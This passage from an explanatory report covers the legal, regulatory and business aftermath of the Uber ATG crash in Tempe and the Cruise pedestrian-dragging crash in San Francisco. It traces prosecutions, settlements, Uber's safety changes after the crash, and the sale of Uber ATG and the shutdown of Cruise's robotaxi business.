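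- meet NHTSA every quarter, with General Motors present.

The order's base term was two years, to September 26, 2026, and NHTSA could extend it by up to a year. Cruise had also reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. This suggests Cruise tended to file incomplete reports, though none of the four had left out anything comparable to the dragging.

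The CPUC opened its case on December 1, 2023, by ordering Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions for giving the agency incomplete information and making misleading public comments about their dealings. Cruise offered to settle five weeks later. It eventually paid $112,500, according to TTNews' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024).

Two more federal inquiries became public in January 2024, as Smart Cities Dive reported. The Justice Department's inquiry led to the criminal case below. The other was by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. There seems to be no public record of how that inquiry ended.

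### The operator's prosecution

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which would normally have handled the Tempe case, had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. To avoid a conflict of interest, it passed the case to Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation, but she did not explain why. She recommended that police get an expert opinion on what the operator should have been able to see, and she returned the case to Maricopa County.

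One likely reason is that a homicide charge requires proof that the defendant's own criminally negligent or reckless conduct caused the death. Uber ATG had broken no Arizona testing rule, and the actions of an operator who was ignoring the company's ban on phones came between its decisions and the crash. But Polk wrote her letter eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber ATG's safety culture, and it is unclear whether they would have changed her mind.

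Prosecutors in Maricopa County charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. Negligent homicide in Arizona means causing a death through a gross failure to perceive a risk. Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, and it does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. Vasquez therefore admitted to knowingly putting another person at serious risk, but not to causing Herzberg's death.

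The offense was an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanor if she completed probation. Her probation ended in July 2026 unless the court changed its length.

The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only," which was to watch the road. On this view, Uber ATG's other failings do not excuse the defendant, because an operator who knows that she is the last safeguard has more reason to pay attention.

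Her lawyers disputed what she had been looking at. They said she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the television show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. This would matter somewhat, because it would make the job itself a source of distraction. Their version doesn't match her original account, which was about the car's tablet, or the NTSB's finding about her personal phone, but in all three she was not watching the road.

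Their better argument, made by her attorney, Albert Jaynes Morrison, was that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen," he told the judge, and he asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The NTSB's evidence about how Uber ATG staffed its cars and supervised its operators supports much of this argument. Dozens of cars drove the same loops night after night, so it was predictable that some operator would be looking away when the software failed.

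That is a strong case against Uber ATG but only a partial defense of Vasquez, because automation complacency is a better excuse for a lapse of attention than for streaming a television show for the whole drive. Holding her responsible seems reasonable, and so does a sentence without prison. It is harder to justify criminally charging only her, when managers with more information and more time to think had designed a job that people were likely to do badly.

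### Cruise's criminal admission

On November 14, 2024, federal prosecutors in San Francisco charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. They settled the case the same day through a deferred prosecution agreement, which meant they would not pursue the charge if Cruise met set terms. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, cooperate with government investigations, run a safety compliance program and report on it every year for three years.

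Prosecutors said they made the agreement because Cruise had investigated itself thoroughly, published the results, pointed out facts that the government would want to know, shared some legally privileged documents and made witnesses available. They also cited the departure of the employees Cruise had identified as responsible. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* called the punishment "relatively light", which is a fair description given that Cruise is a subsidiary of General Motors. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms before November 2027, when the agreement is due to expire. However, Cruise no longer runs cars, so there is much less for a compliance program to cover.

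Cruise's admission to a crime that requires intent is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Cruise had accepted that finding. Both documents cover the one-day report to NHTSA, so they are not simply about different events.

However, much of the apparent conflict between Quinn Emanuel and the prosecutors comes from a difference in scope. Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with every regulator and relied heavily on the attempts to play the Full Video. Prosecutors accepted that Cruise had tried to show NHTSA the video, but their charge concerned the written report.

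The admitted intent may also have been to influence the investigation rather than to hide the dragging from NHTSA. "Impede, obstruct, or influence" are alternatives, and a company can try to influence an investigation by describing its crash in the most favorable way, even if the agency already has a video that shows the rest. That would fit the known facts better, but it is only a plausible reading, because prosecutors did not announce which of the three they meant or whose intent the company was admitting to.

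The two still partly conflict. If someone at Cruise left the dragging out of a federal report in order to influence an investigation, then Quinn Emanuel was too generous in finding that nobody had been shown to mislead regulators intentionally, at least about that report. Neither document is neutral, since Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise had good reasons to sign a cheap settlement whether or not a jury would have convicted it. But Quinn Emanuel had limited its finding to "the evidence reviewed to date", and prosecutors later had information that would not otherwise have been available to them. The admission therefore deserves more weight on the federal report. It does not prove that Cruise also set out to deceive the DMV, because the charge did not cover that.

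### Civil claims

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash for an undisclosed sum. The speed probably mattered as much as the money, because a lawsuit would have let the family's lawyers demand internal emails and question managers under oath. The settlement is one reason so little is known about what Uber's leaders were thinking. Her husband and daughter later sought $10 million from the city of Tempe, arguing that brick paths across the median had encouraged people to cross where there was no crosswalk.

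Cruise also settled with the woman its car had dragged. Claims Journal's *GM Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits to Submitting False Report, Will Pay Fine* (2024) puts the settlement at at least $8 million, but that figure comes from an unnamed person and neither side has confirmed it. If the figure is right, Cruise paid her nearly four times the $2,112,500 it paid in public penalties to NHTSA, the Justice Department and the CPUC.

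Investors in General Motors brought a proposed class action in federal court in Michigan, alleging that the company, Cruise and some of their executives had exaggerated what the technology could do and played down the Cruise car's part in the October 2023 crash. For example, according to a court opinion on FindLaw, Cruise's then chief executive, Dan Ammann, told investors in October 2021 that the company had left its research and development phase and was moving to "commercialization".

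Judge Shalina Kumar narrowed the investors' securities fraud suit on March 28, 2025. She let part of it proceed because the investors had plausibly alleged that some Cruise executives made recklessly false statements, according to *GM's Cruise Must Face Trimmed Securities Fraud Suit* (Chiem, 2025). In February 2026 she dismissed the remaining claims against General Motors and its officers. *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), by Paul, Weiss, the law firm that won that ruling, explains that the surviving claims concerned statements that Cruise was ready to run a commercial robotaxi business. It says General Motors and its officers had not made those statements, and the investors had conceded that each defendant should answer only for its own.

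In late May 2026, the investors suing Cruise asked the judge to certify a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*. Cruise opposed the request, arguing that the lead plaintiffs lacked standing, according to Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit*. The dispute is now mainly about how ready Cruise's technology was for commercial use, so the company could have faced much of this suit even if it had told every regulator about the dragging the morning after the crash.

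## What became of the two programs?

Uber kept its self-driving division for almost three years after the Tempe crash, then merged it into another company, Aurora. General Motors (GM) kept funding Cruise's robotaxis for 14 months after the San Francisco crash, then stopped.

### Uber ATG's return to the road

Uber ATG closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. The center had employed 254 vehicle operators and 16 supervisors at the time of the crash, and Vasquez was among those who lost their jobs. After an internal and an outside review, the division resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh on December 20, 2018. The table, based on the NTSB's final report, compares its practices before and after the crash.

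| | At the time of the crash | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Object's earlier positions | Lost when its classification changed | Kept |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No goal of crossing | Possible goal of crossing |
| Emergency braking | One-second delay | No delay |
| Unavoidable crash | Alert and gentle slowing | Emergency braking to soften the impact |
| Limit on how fast braking could increase | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
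| Volvo's emergency braking | Off in autonomous mode | On |
| Operators per car | One | Two |
| Check on the operator's attention | Occasional review of video | Camera with an immediate alert |
| Maximum time driving | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

The new braking rules alone would have made a large difference in Tempe. If the software had still recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and braking had still been capped at 7 m/s², the car could have reached that cap in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, ignoring any lag in the brakes themselves, suggests that it would have hit Herzberg at about 25 mph, which she might have survived, rather than 39.

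Uber ATG got a better result in its own simulation, which ran the September 2018 version of the software on the circumstances of the crash. The software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid her. But the engineers already knew exactly what had gone wrong, so although the simulation was a good test of whether they had fixed this failure, it showed little about how the car would handle a different one.

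Restoring City Safety, Volvo's emergency braking system, took less than a year. Uber ATG moved its radars to a frequency that did not interfere with Volvo's, and the two companies worked out which system would take priority when both tried to brake. Uber ATG and Volvo had given these two problems as reasons for switching City Safety off. The problems were real, but Uber ATG could evidently have solved them before it put the cars on public roads.

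Uber ATG also brought back the second operator, as Robbie Miller had asked, and added backup monitoring of the road to that operator's duties. A camera tracked the driver's gaze, and if the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber ATG also set up a safety department, independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars, and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. In November 2018 it sent NHTSA a voluntary safety self-assessment.

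The NTSB approved of Uber ATG's changes, with some reservations. It concluded that restoring Volvo's braking reduced the risks of testing, and that the use of a second operator and attention monitoring "begins to address" the failures of oversight. It thought the organizational changes might matter most in the long run. These included the recommended safety management system, which Uber ATG did not expect to finish until 2024.

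Uber ATG was also testing on a much smaller scale. In November 2019 it was still testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. It reported no increase in false alarms since dropping action suppression, but its cars were traveling at 25 mph or less, and a car at that speed needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph. Unnecessary braking is also less dangerous at low speed. The results were therefore little evidence of whether the new rules would work on a road like North Mill Avenue.

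### The sale to Aurora

Investors still valued Uber ATG highly. In 2019, Toyota and the parts maker Denso together invested $667 million in the division, and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $333 million. The deal valued the division at $7.25 billion, according to *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020), a notice from Toyota's law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton.

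On December 7, 2020, Uber agreed to transfer its self-driving division, Uber ATG, to Aurora, a self-driving company founded in 2017, in exchange for shares and no cash. Under the terms described in Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), a filing with the SEC, Uber would also invest $400 million in Aurora and expected to own about 26 percent of the company. Uber, ATG's outside investors and the employees who moved to Aurora would together own about 40 percent. Uber and Aurora would also work together to put self-driving cars on Uber's ride-hailing network. The deal closed in January 2021.

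*Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) cited unnamed sources who said the sale valued Aurora at $10 billion. Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) put Uber ATG's value at about $4 billion, 45 percent below the 2019 figure. That appears to be 40 percent of $10 billion, which would include Uber's $400 million in cash in the division's value. Without the cash, the figure is closer to $3.6 billion, or half the 2019 valuation. All of these numbers are rough because neither Aurora nor the division had publicly traded shares.

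On Uber's *Q4 2020 Earnings Call* (2021), Khosrowshahi explained the sale as the last in a series of deals meant to focus the company on rides and deliveries. Rides had collapsed in the pandemic, and ride bookings in the last quarter of 2020 were 47 percent lower than a year earlier. That quarter, Uber reported an adjusted loss of $72 million for Uber ATG and its other technology projects, down from $130 million a year earlier. The company's total adjusted loss was $454 million, and it had promised to break even on that measure in 2021.

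Uber still had $6.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Within weeks of closing the sale of its self-driving unit, it agreed to buy Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, for about $1.1 billion in stock and cash. It could have kept paying for self-driving research, but it preferred to spend on businesses that might soon make a profit.

### Cruise after the suspension

Vogt resigned from Cruise on November 19, 2023, less than four weeks after the California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, and his co-founder Daniel Kan left the next day. GM's top lawyer, Craig Glidden, and Cruise's head of engineering, Mo Elshenawy, took over as presidents. On December 13, Cruise dismissed nine more leaders, including West and Bleich, and the following day it cut 24 percent of its workforce, about 900 people. Many of them had helped run the commercial service, which had ended.

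Uber had treated its managers very differently from how Cruise treated its own. Eric Meyhofer, who had received Miller's warning, still headed Uber ATG when Uber agreed to sell the unit in 2020.

Cruise had already addressed the pullover maneuver in its November 2023 recall when it hired Steve Kenner as chief safety officer in February 2024. In April it returned manually driven cars to Phoenix streets, and in May it began autonomous driving there with a safety driver. It later extended supervised driving to Dallas and Houston, and in September it returned a few manually driven cars to California. Cruise never restarted its driverless ride service.

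GM seemed committed to bringing the service back. It had cut Cruise's budget for 2024 by about $1 billion, but in June it gave the company another $850 million, and Cruise hired a new chief executive, Marc Whitten. In July, GM shelved the Origin, a purpose-built robotaxi with no steering wheel, and said Cruise would use a new version of the Chevrolet Bolt instead. As Mathews (2024) recounted in Fortune, GM executives had been saying for more than a year that Cruise's robotaxis would soon return.

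On December 10, 2024, GM reversed course and announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business because of "the considerable time and resources that would be needed to scale the business" and an increasingly competitive market (GM, 2024). It planned to merge Cruise's engineers with its own and work on driver assistance for personal cars, building on Super Cruise, its hands-free system that still requires drivers to watch the road. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that running and expanding a robotaxi fleet would take "quite a bit of capital", according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024).

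GM bought control of Cruise for $581 million in 2016, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis* put GM's total spending since then at nearly $10 billion, while Rivard (2024), in *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise*, put it at more than $10 billion.

### Did the crashes end the programs?

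In Cruise's case, one can reasonably argue that the crash killed the program. Because of the crash and the way the company handled it, Cruise lost its California permits, its chief executive, most of its senior leadership and 14 months of driverless operation. Its main competitor, Waymo, kept operating and by late 2024 was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week, while Cruise was providing none.

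GM cited competition in its announcement and did not mention the crash, but Cruise had fallen so far behind largely because its cars had been off the road. GM's other reason was the time and money Cruise would need, and having to rebuild the service from nothing increased both. The official explanation is therefore compatible with the one about the crash.

The suspended California permits only partly explain Cruise's slow return. California was the only state that had suspended the company. Cruise chose to stop in Arizona and Texas, and it could have tried to resume driverless service there without waiting for the California DMV. Its slow pace probably reflected a mix of caution about safety, fear of another scandal, and a smaller budget.

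The case for other causes is mostly financial. Cruise's operating loss was about $1.9 billion in 2022, before the crash, and about $2.7 billion in 2023. Ford and Volkswagen had pulled out of their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022 without any comparable crash, and Ford gave similar reasons, citing the time and cost of making such a business profitable. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* cited both the losses and the crash, and both seem to have mattered. GM might well have lost patience without the crash, but Barra would then have been deciding whether to close a growing service with paying customers, which would have been much harder to defend.

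The crash is a weaker explanation for Uber's sale of its self-driving division, Uber ATG. The division lost nine months of public testing and its permission to test in Arizona, and it was still driving very cautiously at the end of 2019. But its leadership stayed in place, and the investors who put in $1 billion knew about the crash. California gave it a new testing permit in February 2020, just before the pandemic hit Uber's main business. Transport Topics (2020) linked the sale to Uber's loss of revenue in the pandemic. Four months after Uber's deal, its rival Lyft agreed to sell its own self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million. Lyft had not had a fatal crash, but it faced the same collapse in rides and the same pressure to show a profit.

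The crash could still have contributed indirectly. Uber would have found it harder to give away a division that was ready to carry passengers, and Uber ATG might have been closer to that point if it had not spent most of 2018 off the road. It is unclear how much closer, but a division whose software failed as it did in Tempe was not close to launching a commercial service.

### Where the technology and people went

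GM bought out Cruise's remaining shareholders in early 2025, cut about half of the staff and absorbed the rest. Later that year it hired Sterling Anderson, a co-founder of Aurora, to run its product development, and began rehiring some former Cruise employees. In October 2025, GM announced that in 2028 it would introduce a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road on highways, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ. It said it was drawing on Cruise's software and five million driverless miles. A highway-only system will encounter fewer pedestrians, but GM will again have to decide what a car should do after a collision when nobody is watching the road.

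Aurora took on Uber ATG's 1,200 employees, which tripled its workforce, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). In its accounts for the end of 2021, Aurora (2021) valued the unfinished research it had acquired, mostly from Uber ATG and two smaller companies, at $617.2 million. Aurora (2020) had said from the start that the new team would work on trucks first, although Uber had closed its own self-driving truck project in 2018 to concentrate on cars.

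In its *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2021 Shareholder Letter* (2022), Aurora promised autonomous trucks in late 2023 and ride-hailing in late 2024, but it missed both dates. The trucks started driverless commercial runs in 2025 and had passed 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026, according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Some carried an observer at a partner's request. Aurora said in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that a new fleet would run without observers, and it launched those trucks in July.

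Roush, the company that fits Aurora's equipment, aimed to reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that in October Aurora expected its 2027 revenue to be 150 percent above its late-2026 level. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this comes from Uber ATG's work, because Aurora already had its own system when it bought the division, and six years of development have followed.

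Uber now offers robotaxis that other companies develop. It began matching riders with Waymo's cars in Phoenix in 2023 and in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. It has also offered cars from the Chinese company WeRide in Abu Dhabi since December 2024. In August 2024 it agreed to put Cruise's cars on its app the following year, but GM closed the robotaxi business before any arrived. Uber has since resumed spending its own money on the vehicles. In July 2025 it agreed to invest $300 million in the carmaker Lucid and to put at least 20,000 Lucid robotaxis, with a driving system developed by Nuro, on its network over six years.
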